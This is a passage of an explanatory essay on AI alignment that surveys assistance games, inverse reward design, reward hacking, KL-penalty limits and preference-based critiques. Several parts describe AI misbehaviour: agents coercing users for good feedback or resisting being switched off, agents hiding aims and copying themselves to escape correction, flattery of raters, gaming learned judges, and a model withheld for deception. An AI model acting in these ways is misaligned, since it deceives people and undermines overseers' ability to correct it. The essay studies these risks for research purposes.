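If the machine ignored the human's move, its average value for $t$ would be 0.5. Making 90 paperclips or 90 staples would then be worth 45 on average, and making 50 of each would be worth 50, so the machine would make 50 of each.

Now suppose the machine watches her, and she makes whatever she values more. If she makes two paperclips, she teaches the machine, without trying to, that $t$ is above 0.5. Its average estimate of $t$ rises to 0.75, so it makes 90 paperclips, worth 67.5 on average.

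She can do better by considering how the machine will respond to her choice. If $t$ is 0.49, she slightly prefers staples: two staples are worth 1.02 to her, and one of each is worth 1.00. But if she makes two staples, the machine will make 90 more, worth 45.9 to her, whereas if she makes one of each, it will make 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses her 0.02 on her own turn but gains her 4.1 on the machine's.

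To find exactly when this pays, add up both turns. Two paperclips followed by 90 are worth $92t$, two staples followed by 90 are worth $92(1-t)$, and one of each followed by 50 of each is worth 51 whatever $t$ is. One of each is therefore her best choice when

$$\frac{41}{92} \le t \le \frac{51}{92}$$

or roughly from 0.446 to 0.554. The machine's responses are also its best ones. After one of each, the average $t$ is 0.5 and it should make 50 of each. After two paperclips, $t$ lies between 0.554 and 1, with an average of 0.777, so 90 paperclips are worth about 70. Neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

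The average worth of everything the two of them make, over all values of $t$, shows where the benefit comes from:

| What the players do | Average total |
|---|---|
| The machine ignores her move | 51.50 |
| She makes what she values more, and the machine learns from it | 69.00 |
| She makes one of each when $t$ is between 0.446 and 0.554 | 69.27 |
| The machine knows $t$ from the start | 69.28 |

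Almost all of the gain comes from the machine learning from her choice. Deliberate teaching adds 5 when $t$ is exactly 0.5 but only 0.27 on average, because $t$ is seldom in the range where it helps. With teaching, though, the machine does nearly as well as if it knew $t$. It has only three options, so her choice among three signals gives it almost all the information it needs. Teaching over too wide a range of $t$ lowers the total. If she made one of each whenever $t$ was between a third and two-thirds, the total would fall to 68.1, which is worse than not teaching.

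The signals work only if both players read them the same way. The game has another stable solution, in which two staples mean "make paperclips" and two paperclips mean "make staples". She does slightly worse on her own turn under this reversed code, but neither player would gain by abandoning it alone. If she used the ordinary code and the machine used the reversed one, the machine would make 90 of the wrong item. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the best pair of strategies as the best plan the two could agree on before she learns $\theta$. They leave open how a real person and machine would arrive at a shared plan.

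Larger games are hard to solve. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the best joint strategy depends only on the present state and the machine's current beliefs about $\theta$, which makes assistance games much easier to solve than cooperative games with hidden information in general. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduces the remaining computation by an exponential factor and relaxes the assumption that the human is rational. In the larger games this made solvable, the simulated human still chose actions to teach the robot, and the robot interpreted them as teaching.

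### Why watching an expert is not enough

Inverse reinforcement learning also infers a reward function from people's behaviour, but a machine that adopts that function as its own may do the wrong thing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that did this after watching people in the morning would try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by having the robot maximise the person's reward instead of its own copy of it.

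The other difficulty is that inverse reinforcement learning traditionally assumes the person acts as if nobody were watching. Someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor teacher. The robot would learn more if she showed it where the spare coffee is and what happens if the pot stays on the hot plate, and if it asked what the button with the steam symbol is for. In an assistance game, this kind of teaching and asking is part of good play, because the human takes the machine's presence into account when she acts.

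Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared two kinds of demonstrator on a simulated map with rewards in several places. An "expert" demonstrator went straight to the highest reward and stayed there, so the robot learned where that was and little else. A demonstrator that chose its path to inform the robot also visited the other high-reward area. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, robots that had seen the informative path were later better at maximising the true reward. Both demonstrators were programs, so the experiment doesn't show that people would teach in this way.

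### Why the uncertainty cannot be averaged away

A sceptic might say that none of this needs a new kind of machine. A robot that is unsure which of several utility functions is correct can weight each by its probability, add them up, and maximise the result like any other utility function.

A robot that is unsure what people want should act like one with a fixed objective if it can never learn more. Suppose a vacuum robot finds a heap of dry leaves on a child's bedroom floor. With probability 0.9, the family wants the leaves gone, and vacuuming them gains 3 points. With probability 0.1, the leaves are part of a collection, and vacuuming them loses 17 points. Vacuuming is worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 17 = 1 point on average, and leaving the heap alone is worth 0. The robot should therefore vacuum, as it would if its fixed objective gave one point for removing leaves.

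But suppose the child's mother is in the next room, and interrupting her loses the robot half a point. If the robot asks first and vacuums only if she agrees, it can expect 0.9 × 3 − 0.5 = 2.2 points, so asking is now the best option. The standard robot would never ask, because its designer averaged the possibilities in advance and its objective therefore gives one point for removing the leaves, whatever she answers.

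In general, if $o$ is an answer or any other observation that may come before the robot has to choose,

$$\sum_o P(o)\,\max_a \mathbb{E}\big[U_\theta(a)\mid o\big] \;\ge\; \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[U_\theta(a)\big]$$

The left side is the expected value if the robot chooses after the observation, and the right side is the expected value if it chooses now. The dust sensor was valuable for the same reason, but here the robot is uncertain about what the family wants. Russell regards this flow of information about preferences while the machine is running as the main difference between his model and the standard one.

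The inequality does not say that the robot will always ask. If interrupting the mother cost more than 1.7 points, the robot would do better to vacuum at once, although it is exactly as uncertain as before. (The off-switch game applies the same reasoning to a person who may stop the machine.)

RLHF falls between the two designs. It most closely resembles an assistance game in which the machine first learns and then acts alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that in the second phase the machine should maximise reward for the average $\theta$ in its beliefs, since nothing more can change them. The reward model in RLHF has a similar role, since it too usually stays fixed. A chatbot may ask clarifying questions only because raters liked answers that included them, without being uncertain about what the user wants. In a full assistance game, a user's correction or silence would change the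 machine's beliefs about the objective during the conversation.

Training on feedback has taught chatbots to give people the answers they expect, even false ones. According to ERR Novaator, Russell suggests that a machine that is never fully certain of its objective, and is concerned with everyone's interests, could avoid this kind of flattery. Uncertainty alone would probably not be enough. If raters prefer flattering answers and the machine treats their ratings as accurate evidence of what people want, more ratings will make it more confident that people want flattery. It would also need a realistic account of why people sometimes approve of things that are bad for them.

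### A written objective as evidence

Engineers will keep writing reward functions because they are a convenient way to tell a machine what to do. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the machine should treat these functions as one more piece of human behaviour to interpret.

In one example, Alice designs a robot that should reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where possible. She has only dirt paths and lawns in mind, but the robot then meets lava. Her reward function gives no sensible guidance about lava, so a robot that takes it literally may drive straight in. In the world Alice imagined, a function that penalised lava heavily would have produced the same behaviour as hers, because there was no lava to avoid. A robot that knows which world she had in mind can therefore infer that her function is good evidence of what she wants regarding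 grass, but no evidence regarding lava.

Formally, let $w^*$ be the weights that Alice truly puts on features of the world such as grass and dirt, and $\tilde w$ the weights she writes down. Let $\tilde M$ be the environment she has in mind, $\xi$ a path through it, and $\phi(\xi)$ a count of each feature along the path. The central assumption is that she tends to write weights that would lead to good results in that environment:

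$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \exp\Big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[\, w^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \,\big]\Big)$$

The expectation is over the paths a robot would take in $\tilde M$ if it followed $\tilde w$, and $\beta$ measures how good a designer she is. Bayes' rule then gives probabilities for $w^*$ given her choice of $\tilde w$. The later paper *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains that this calculation requires the set of reward functions the designer could have chosen and how the machine would have behaved under each.

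Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this with how people understand speech. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so. The robot likewise interprets what Alice wrote by considering what else she might have written. They also give a simple approximation, in which the robot works out how it would have behaved in the training environment under the written reward, treats that behaviour as $\beta$ demonstrations from Alice, and runs ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on them.

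Even if this robot knows that lava may be bad, it might well drive through it if it maximised its expected reward, because it cannot ask anyone and would act on the average of the plausible reward weights. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say so in an appendix, and make the robot averse to risk. It samples plausible weights and, at each step of a possible path, assumes whichever weights are worst for that step. The caution therefore comes from a planning rule that the designers add, and the uncertainty only determines where the rule applies.

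They tested this in simulated grid worlds. Alice's training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while 5% of each test map was lava. In one version, lava resembled the target on one sensor and grass on another, an ambiguity that could lead to reward hacking. In harder versions, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 raw measurements for each square. The robot that inferred Alice's intentions drove onto lava less often than one that followed her reward function literally. Both did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as the target before the robot could take any uncertainty into account.

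More generally, the robot can allow only for mistakes that its set of possible reward functions can express. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used rewards that are weighted sums of the features. They note that if a robot saw terrain only as mixtures of red, green and blue, probably no such sum would describe what Alice wants. They also assumed that the designer's errors follow a simple pattern, without the consistent biases that real designers may have.

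### Leaving unfamiliar things alone

A robot that assumes the worst about anything unfamiliar will avoid lava, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that it will also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. They expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be the key to using the robot's uncertainty well. By asking, the robot can learn whether it has found gold or lava, which it can't learn from a general rule of caution.

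The worst case also depends on what the robot compares each path with. If it compares them with staying where it is, staying put has no uncertainty, so it looks safe whenever the robot is very unsure of the rewards. Staying put may be acceptable in a garden, but not halfway across a road. In a preliminary comparison, the robot did best when it compared each path with its typical behaviour in training. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this to how closely their test maps resembled the training maps.

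Russell claims that a machine in an assistance game will generally be cautious even without a special rule telling it to be. It will be "minimally invasive", meaning that it will help the person while avoiding changes to things whose value it does not know. This caution needs some further explanation, because uncertainty alone does not favour leaving things as they are. If moving a vase is as likely to gain its owner 5 points as to lose 5, the average gain is zero, so a robot has no reason to prefer leaving the vase to moving it.

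Russell credits the result to *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), by Rohin Shah and colleagues. The title suggests that the current state of the world breaks the tie, because people have already arranged much of their surroundings to suit themselves. If the vase has stood on the same table for years, the robot might put the chance that the owner likes it there at 80%. The expected value of moving it is then 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 5 = −3. The evidence is weaker for things nobody chose, such as a leaking roof or a disease, so a sensible robot would be more willing to change them.

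This is more flexible than Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy of holding every omitted attribute at its present value, because the robot weighs the likely loss against the likely gain and can revise both estimates when the owner speaks. Russell adds that even a machine that knows nothing about someone's preferences can take actions that give the person more options. Unlocking a door would be an example, since a person who does not want to go through it can stay where she is.

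### When an assistant cannot make things worse

"Provably beneficial" refers to the result that a machine that solves an assistance game has non-negative value to the human. Russell says this holds under certain assumptions about the support and bias of the machine's prior, and cites the 2016 paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The theorems in the body of that paper are about how to find the best strategies and why people should teach, but a short argument shows why a result of this kind should hold.

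Compare every possible pair of strategies for the human and the machine. In one pair, the machine does nothing and the human lives as she would have without it. The solution of the game is the pair with the highest expected reward, so it must do at least as well as this one:

$$V(\pi^{H*}, \pi^{R*}) \;\ge\; V(\pi^{H}_{\text{alone}}, \text{idle})$$

The argument is sound, but it depends on several assumptions. The machine must have a harmless way of doing nothing, and it must find the solution, or at least something better than doing nothing. The human must follow her part of the solution, or the machine must know how she departs from it. The prior $P_0$ must also be accurate, because the expectation is an average over it.

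Suppose the heap of leaves is a collection, but the robot's prior gives that possibility zero probability. This is a failure of support, meaning that the prior excludes the truth. The robot sees no reason to ask and destroys the collection. No later evidence can correct its belief, because Bayes' rule never raises a probability from zero.

Bias is a less obvious problem. The robot can be uncertain about families' preferences, as the design requires, and still be too confident. Suppose it puts the chance of a collection at 1% when the true chance is 20%. It expects 2.8 points from vacuuming at once and about 2.5 from asking, so it vacuums. Vacuuming at once actually averages 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 17 = −1 point, so families would be better off without the robot.

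Even with a perfect prior, the guarantee holds only on average. If asking took 2 points off the score, a robot with the correct figure of 10% would vacuum without asking, and one family in ten would lose its collection. The basic game also assumes a single human whose preferences never change. With several people, the machine needs some way to weigh their preferences against each other. Russell warns that if preferences can change, a machine might gradually shape them into something easier to satisfy, much as propaganda does. He lists both as open problems.

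### Why Russell regrets the word "alignment"

In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dropped the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed it to be deceptive and misaligned in other ways. "I think it's about time," Russell said of the decision in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (7 October 2026), in Ukrainian, gives a fuller account of his remarks. He said he now regrets introducing the term "value alignment" because he thinks it has led people to believe that the only solution is a perfectly aligned machine that knows exactly what they want and helps them get it. He called that goal unattainable. He also rejected the idea that developers can align a system once and then leave it to run by itself.

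Most of this follows from Russell's own principles, although the headline makes it sound like a retreat. Starting with an uncertain machine is pointless if engineers can find out exactly what people want before they switch it on. A machine also doesn't have to know someone's preferences exactly to be useful. In the paperclip game, learning which of three ranges $t$ falls in is worth almost as much as learning $t$ itself.

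Russell's position seems to have shifted on how far the learning can go. Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues ended their 2016 paper by recommending machines that "provably converge to the right purpose as they go along". That suggests a machine that eventually loses its uncertainty and then maximises a known objective, as in the standard model. But if perfect alignment is unattainable, the machine has to remain uncertain, and people have to keep correcting it, for as long as it is in use.

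## The case for keeping stated objectives and correcting them

If people have to keep correcting a machine for as long as they use it, a simpler design than Russell's may be enough. People could give the machine an objective, watch what it does, and change the objective when something goes wrong. Defenders of this approach mostly accept that the first objective will be incomplete, but they think people can correct it in time.

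### A single number as the goal

Researchers in reinforcement learning often start from the reward hypothesis of Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders. It holds that everything people mean by goals amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number that an agent receives over time. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which Sutton co-wrote, proposes that maximising reward in a rich enough environment would also produce most or all of the abilities people associate with intelligence. A squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger still has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead other squirrels about where they are. AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, received a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and it discovered new opening sequences in Go.

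People don't have to write the reward down in advance. Silver and colleagues note that it can come from a thumbs-up, a survey or a spoken remark, so people can reward things they recognise but cannot define. This partly answers the objection that people can't put everything they care about into a formula.

However, the hypothesis explains how a machine becomes capable, and a capable machine may still have a bad goal. Silver and colleagues expect many different rewards to produce similar abilities. If so, a badly chosen reward could produce as capable a machine as a well-chosen one, which is what worries Russell. The kitchen robot that Silver and colleagues describe, which maximises cleanliness, learns social skills partly to encourage young children to make less mess. It could use the same skills to frighten the children out of the kitchen, and a reward for cleanliness gives it no reason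 to prefer encouragement.

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) argue for rewarding each objective separately instead of combining them into a single number. Suppose a robot earns 1 point for a clean plate and loses 10,000 for scalding a child. It will accept a one-in-a-million risk of scalding in return for any gain worth more than a hundredth of a clean plate. A robot that kept the two scores separate could first reject every plan whose risk of scalding exceeded a set limit and then choose the remaining plan that cleaned the most plates, although someone would still have to think of scalding as a harm to include.

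### Rewards that users keep adjusting

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Sutton have since proposed a way to correct rewards while an agent is running, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They expect future agents to learn mainly from long streams of their own experience. They think human ratings limit such agents, because a rater judges an action before seeing its results and may mark down a good strategy that she doesn't understand. An expert rating a cake recipe, for example, can only predict how the cake will taste to the person who eats it. Silver and Sutton would therefore take rewards from measurable consequences, such as exam results, heart rate or the eater's own report.

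They do not propose to maximise one such measurement forever. A neural network would combine the signals in a way that depends on what the user asks for. In a simple version, the reward is a weighted sum $r_w = \sum_i w_i g_i$ of the signals $g_i$, and the system solves two problems, one inside the other:

$$\max_w \; \mathbb{E}\big[F(\pi_w)\big] \quad\text{where}\quad \pi_w = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_w(t)\Big]$$

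Here $\pi_w$ is the policy that does best with weights $w$, and $F$ is the user's satisfaction with it. If the user asks to get fitter, the weights might favour steps, sleep and a low resting heart rate. If the agent then makes her walk until her knees hurt, she complains, and the weight on steps falls. Silver and Sutton argue that people could likewise correct a machine that makes paperclips long before it uses up the Earth's resources. They compare this with how people revise the goals they set for each other when somebody exploits them. They admit that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment", and that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act alone for long periods.

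Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem on updating a proxy gives some support to this kind of scheme, but it assumes that the machine leaves people free to make the updates. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of reinforcement learning agents, thinks a capable agent would not. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he writes that the fitness agent could strap the user's step counter to a paint shaker, or force her to exercise and prevent her from switching it off. If her feedback counts towards the reward, the agent has a reason to threaten her into giving good feedback. He argues that adjusting the weights does not help if every possible setting rewards something terrible.

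This is too pessimistic for a fitness app that can't threaten anyone, and Byrnes himself expects corrections to work for some time. His objection applies to agents that can plan around their users. If such an agent plans with today's weights, changing them will lower its score, so it gains by hiding whatever would make her complain. If it instead plans for whatever reward it will receive later, it gains by steering her towards weights that are easy to satisfy. In an assistance game, by contrast, the machine has a reason to listen, because her complaint is evidence about what it is already trying to increase.

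One possible fix is to reward the agent only for what happens in the next hour. Byrnes thinks this might well reduce its motive to overpower anyone, but would also remove the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want. He quotes Silver, who said on a podcast that he does not claim to have the answers and that the problem needs an enormous amount of research.

### Guardrails and ordinary engineering

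Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, would build the safeguards into the machine's planning. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) and in later talks, he describes a machine that predicts the results of its possible actions and searches for those with the lowest cost. Part of the cost measures progress on the task. Other parts are guardrail objectives, which designers build in and which the machine cannot unlearn. In symbols, the machine looks for the actions $a$ that minimise

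$$C_{\text{task}}(\hat s(a)) + \sum_k \lambda_k\, G_k(\hat s(a))$$

where $\hat s(a)$ is the state it predicts, $G_k$ measures how badly that state violates guardrail $k$, and $\lambda_k$ is the weight on the guardrail. For a robot carrying a knife, one guardrail might give a high cost to any plan that brings the blade near a person, so the robot takes a longer route. The machine checks this cost every time it plans, and designers could add another guardrail without training the whole system again.

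A guardrail, like the penalty for touching the coffee robot's off switch, can only cover a danger that someone has thought of and that the machine can predict. Byrnes says in his reply to Silver and Sutton, as in his earlier reply to LeCun, that the technical problem of giving such a machine the right motives remains unsolved. LeCun expects engineers to find the gaps in the guardrails gradually. He often compares the task to making jet engines reliable, which took years of refinement but didn't require a general theory of safety.

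Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, rely more on institutions in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to hand important decisions to systems they don't trust. In their view, a system has to do well at less important tasks before anyone gives it a consequential one. A machine that takes instructions too literally, such as one that would give people tumours to study cancer, would fail at those and never get control of a hospital. Audits, monitoring, limited permissions and automatic cut-offs would catch many of the remaining faults.

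That argument is persuasive for faults that appear in small tasks. The worrying case is a machine that behaves well in small tasks because doing so serves its goal. Byrnes argues that when an agent cooperates in the 95% of situations where cooperation benefits it, people wrongly expect it to cooperate in the other 5% too.

### Machines that already know what people mean

The machine in the tumour example is assumed to be able to run worldwide medical trials, but it doesn't seem to understand why anyone wants a cure. Thorstad's exchange with GPT-4o suggests that this picture of AI is outdated. Language models have been trained on a great deal of text about what people want and what they leave unsaid.

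AI companies now rely on this understanding. OpenAI publishes a *Model Spec*, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models. Both describe in ordinary prose how a model should behave. The *Model Spec* puts OpenAI's own rules above a developer's instructions, and the developer's above a user's. It also tells the model to consider what people intend as well as what they literally ask for. Much of Anthropic's constitution explains the reasons for its guidance, and it includes a short list of absolute prohibitions. These are still stated objectives, but nobody has to define "harm" in code, and the companies can revise the text when they find a problem.

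The usual reply is that understanding a wish does not mean wanting to fulfil it. Byrnes imagines someone watching a man called Ahmed queue for ice cream. The observer learns what Ahmed wants and how to get it, but she has a reason to join the queue only if she already likes ice cream. Hunters also understand the animals they kill. A machine could know exactly which actions its owner would object to and use that knowledge to hide them from her.

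Byrnes accepts that this reply is weaker against language models. A language model writes by predicting the next word, so when it learns to predict kind words, it also learns to produce them. He therefore treats the apparent kindness of current models as some evidence of real kindness. He expects this evidence to weaken as more of a system's ability comes from reinforcement learning, which rewards whatever gets results. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he predicts that machines that follow their objectives too literally will again become a serious problem, because reward functions "are written in code, not in natural language".

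That argument is weaker than it sounds, because the reward code can call on a second language model that interprets a written specification and scores the first model's answers against it. Byrnes answers that a learned judge changes how the first model games the reward but doesn't stop it, because the first model is now rewarded for anything the judge mistakes for good behaviour. Human judges have the same weakness. Lehman (2025) cites models that flatter users to get good feedback as a sign that nobody yet knows how to design robust rewards for complicated tasks. How much a written specification helps therefore depends on how hard training pushes the model to find the judge's mistakes.

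### Stopping before the proxy goes wrong

Designers can optimise a proxy less hard by stopping training early. Marklund and colleagues proved that a good stopping point exists but gave no way to find it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) offers a rule for when to stop, for designers who can say how wrong their proxy might be. Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

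A policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates give how often it takes each action in each state. The possible policies fill a solid with flat faces, and a reward function is a direction in that space. Training on a proxy reward moves the point in the proxy's direction until it reaches a face, and then along the face. If the true reward, which captures what people want, points less than 90° away from the proxy, both rewards increase until the point reaches the face. Moving along the face still increases the proxy reward, though more slowly, and may lower the true reward.

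Let $\alpha$ be the angle between the direction of travel and the proxy, and let $\theta$ be the largest possible angle between the proxy and the true reward. The proxy then improves at $\cos\alpha$ times its maximum rate. In the worst case, the true reward lies on the far side of the proxy, at an angle of $\alpha+\theta$ from the direction of travel. It starts to fall when that angle passes 90°, which is when

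$$\cos\alpha < \sin\theta$$

Training should therefore stop once the proxy's rate of improvement drops below $\sin\theta$ times its maximum. This threshold is half the maximum rate for $\theta = 30°$ and about a tenth for $\theta = 6°$.

Optimising the proxy eventually reduced the true reward in 19.3% of 30,400 simulated cases. The stopping rule prevented this every time, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as any reward within angle $\theta$ of the proxy might fall, even though the true reward would often have kept rising. The guarantee also fails if the designer underestimates $\theta$. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle by checking the proxy against a more expensive standard, such as expert judgement. They recommend the method mainly where avoiding a decline is essential.

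### Staying close to a trusted model

RLHF usually limits optimisation with a penalty for departing from the starting model. If $\pi_0$ is that model and $\pi$ the trained one, developers maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_x \pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}$$

where $U$ is the proxy reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how strongly a typical answer $x$ from the trained model suggests that it did not come from the original. Answers that the original would almost never give are expensive.

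*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the penalty's success depends on how rare large errors in the reward are. The reward is $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value of an answer and $X$ is the error. The best policy multiplies the original probability of each answer by $e^{U/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1.

Suppose $V$ and $X$ are independent in the original model's answers and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Because $e^{U/\beta} = e^{V/\beta}e^{X/\beta}$, training raises the average of each by $1/\beta$. The average score therefore rises by 2 when $\beta = 1$ and by 4 when $\beta = 0.5$, and half of the rise is real improvement in both cases. The errors inflate the score, but the answers keep getting better as the penalty weakens. Kwa and colleagues prove that true value can grow without limit in this way whenever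 $V$ has no upper limit and $V$ and $X$ are independent and light-tailed, meaning roughly that large values become rare at least exponentially fast.

If the errors are heavy-tailed, the model can raise its average score with less divergence by leaving almost all of its answers unchanged and very occasionally giving one whose score is far too high. The table gives the divergence, in natural-logarithm units, for two versions of this strategy, each of which adds roughly 10 points or more to the average score.

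| Chance of an error larger than $x$ | 1 answer in 100 has an error above 1,000 | 1 answer in 100,000 has an error above 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | About 5,000 | About 5,000,000 |
| $e^{-x}$ (exponential) | 9.9 | 10 |
| $x^{-3}$ (heavy-tailed) | 0.15 | 0.0003 |

In the heavy-tailed row, the divergence shrinks towards zero as the errors get larger and rarer, so increasing $\beta$ does not remove the opportunity. The average true value stays about where it started because nearly every answer is unchanged. "Catastrophic" is a strong word for leaving people no better off than they were with the original model, though the outcome could be worse if the rare answers did serious harm.

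The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seem to have light tails. One model's scores for 16,000 generated texts roughly followed a bell curve. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores, and producing the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average score by only about 0.02, at a divergence of about 13. They could not search every possible text, however. Light tails also don't guarantee that selecting for high scores improves quality if the errors depend on quality. If errors occur only in mediocre answers, for example, the very highest scores go to mediocre answers with large errors, and selecting for high scores brings quality back to average. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

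Another objection concerns the starting model, which developers trust because it imitates people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, with Russell as a co-author, point out that a good predictor has to allow for things people would never do. Suppose no operator would disable a certain alarm, but the situation is missing from the model's training data and the model assigns that action a probability of one in a thousand. An agent could then disable the alarm one time in a thousand without departing from the model at all.

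An agent has much more freedom to pursue its reward in new situations. One hypothesis is that people behave normally until some event that has never happened before, and then do whatever maximises the agent's reward. If this takes 20 more bits to describe than the hypothesis that they always behave normally, a predictor that favours short descriptions gives it about a millionth as much weight. Past data cannot lower that ratio, because both hypotheses fit it equally well. Once the event happens, the agent can pursue its reward almost without restraint, at a total divergence of about 20 bits for the rest of its life. More data helps only as simple events that have never happened run out, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extraordinarily slowly.

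The proof concerns an ideal predictor that no computer could run. In an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model, Cohen and colleagues found that it also tended not to rule out simple behaviours, and that an agent trained with the penalty exploited this. They call the result bad but not catastrophic. As a remedy, they propose a starting model that asks for help when it is unsure what a person would do, which is close to Russell's own design. No computer could run the ideal version of that model either, and they had no way to test the proposal.

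### Faults that show in time

All these proposals leave people to find the remaining faults and fix them. Byrnes calls this "the usual agent debugging loop". Developers train an agent, watch it, and if it misbehaves, switch it off, change the reward or the training environment, and try again. He thinks the loop works well now. In the comments on his essay, he predicted that companies would soon use it to correct the dishonesty of o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, without new ideas.

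Byrnes expects the correction loop to fail once an agent plans well enough to prepare for correction. Such an agent might hide its aims and copy itself elsewhere before anyone noticed a problem. Less capable agents would probably try this first and get caught, which should serve as a warning. But he fears that developers would train away the visible signs and conclude that they had solved the problem.

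Silver and Sutton suggest that the physical world may give people more time, since even a drug designed by AI needs trials, which take time. This is less reassuring for an agent that works entirely in software. OpenAI's tests did find the deception in GPT-6.1 Astra before its planned release, as the debugging loop requires. But the case also suggests that dishonesty is harder to remove than Byrnes predicted, and the tests don't show how much deception went undetected. Correction is enough only if people can detect a fault while they can still change the machine, and if the change removes the fault as well as its visible signs.

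## The case that human preferences are the wrong target

People who correct a machine need a standard for what counts as a fault, and Russell's standard is what people prefer. Some critics agree that a fixed objective is a mistake but doubt that preferences should replace it. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call the view they oppose "preferentist". On this view, a utility function describes what a person values, a rational agent maximises expected utility, and an AI system should satisfy its user's preferences, or some combination of its users' preferences if it serves many people.

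Russell expected difficulties here and titled one chapter of *Human Compatible* "Complications: Us". He has since co-written papers on people who disagree with each other and people who change their minds. Those papers answer some of the criticism and concede much of the rest.

### The reasons behind a preference

A preference ranks two options but doesn't include the reason for the ranking. Suppose a woman takes the bus to work instead of driving, either because it is cheaper or because she promised her daughter to pollute less. Both reasons produce the same ranking today, but if her employer starts to pay for fuel and parking, she would switch to driving only if her reason was the money. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from such reasons, and from values like honesty and health, so a machine that learns only the rankings will often guess wrongly about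 new options. They suggest modelling a decision in three steps: the person judges the options by each value separately, weighs these judgements against each other where she can, and then chooses.

Russell can accept most of this. Preferences in his sense cover whole futures, so a future in which she keeps her promise can rank above an otherwise identical one in which she breaks it. A reward function that depends only on the present state can't capture the difference unless the state includes a record of the promise, but engineers can add one. The hidden parameter $\theta$ in an assistance game can also describe her reasons.

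The objection that some preferences do not deserve satisfaction is harder to answer. A person may want something cruel, or may have learned to want very little because nothing better was ever available. Expected utility theory covers how to satisfy preferences but not which ones are acceptable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose that an AI system follow standards suited to its role. In their account, a good assistant admits that it may not know what the user wants, helps her think through hard choices without making them for her, lets her values develop, and may refuse to hurt other people. They argue that RLHF already works somewhat like this, because developers usually ask raters whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, and seldom whether the raters would enjoy it.

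### Values with no common scale

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must choose between a democratic country where she risks severe poverty and a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may be unable to say that either is better, and yet not regard them as equally good. A small improvement shows the difference. Let $A$ be life in the secure country, $A^+$ the same life with a slightly larger flat, and $B$ life in the democracy. She would obviously take $A^+$ over $A$, but the larger flat does not help her choose between the countries. If being unable to choose meant that two options had equal utility, then

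$$U(A)=U(B), \qquad U(A^+)=U(B), \qquad U(A^+)>U(A)$$

and no function satisfies all three.

Spizzirri (2025), in *The Specification Trap*, takes this problem from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who argued that liberty, equality, mercy and other values have no common measure. Spizzirri writes that if Berlin is right, the true utility function that the machine in an assistance game is meant to estimate does not exist. Russell's machine is uncertain about which utility function a person has, but it assumes that she has one. It would therefore treat the woman's hesitation as a sign that the two countries are worth about the same to her, and predict that the larger flat would settle the matter.

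The machine could instead keep several utility functions for her and treat one option as better only if all of them rank it higher. Spizzirri replies that this postpones the problem, because the machine still has to act when they disagree. It must then use a hidden weighting, choose arbitrarily or ask a person every time, which he thinks is impractical on a large scale. His reply is strong if the machine allocates a national budget, but weaker for a personal assistant, which can explain what each country offers and leave the decision to her. In narrow tasks such as buying groceries, people trade quality against price without much trouble, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single score can be appropriate for such tasks.

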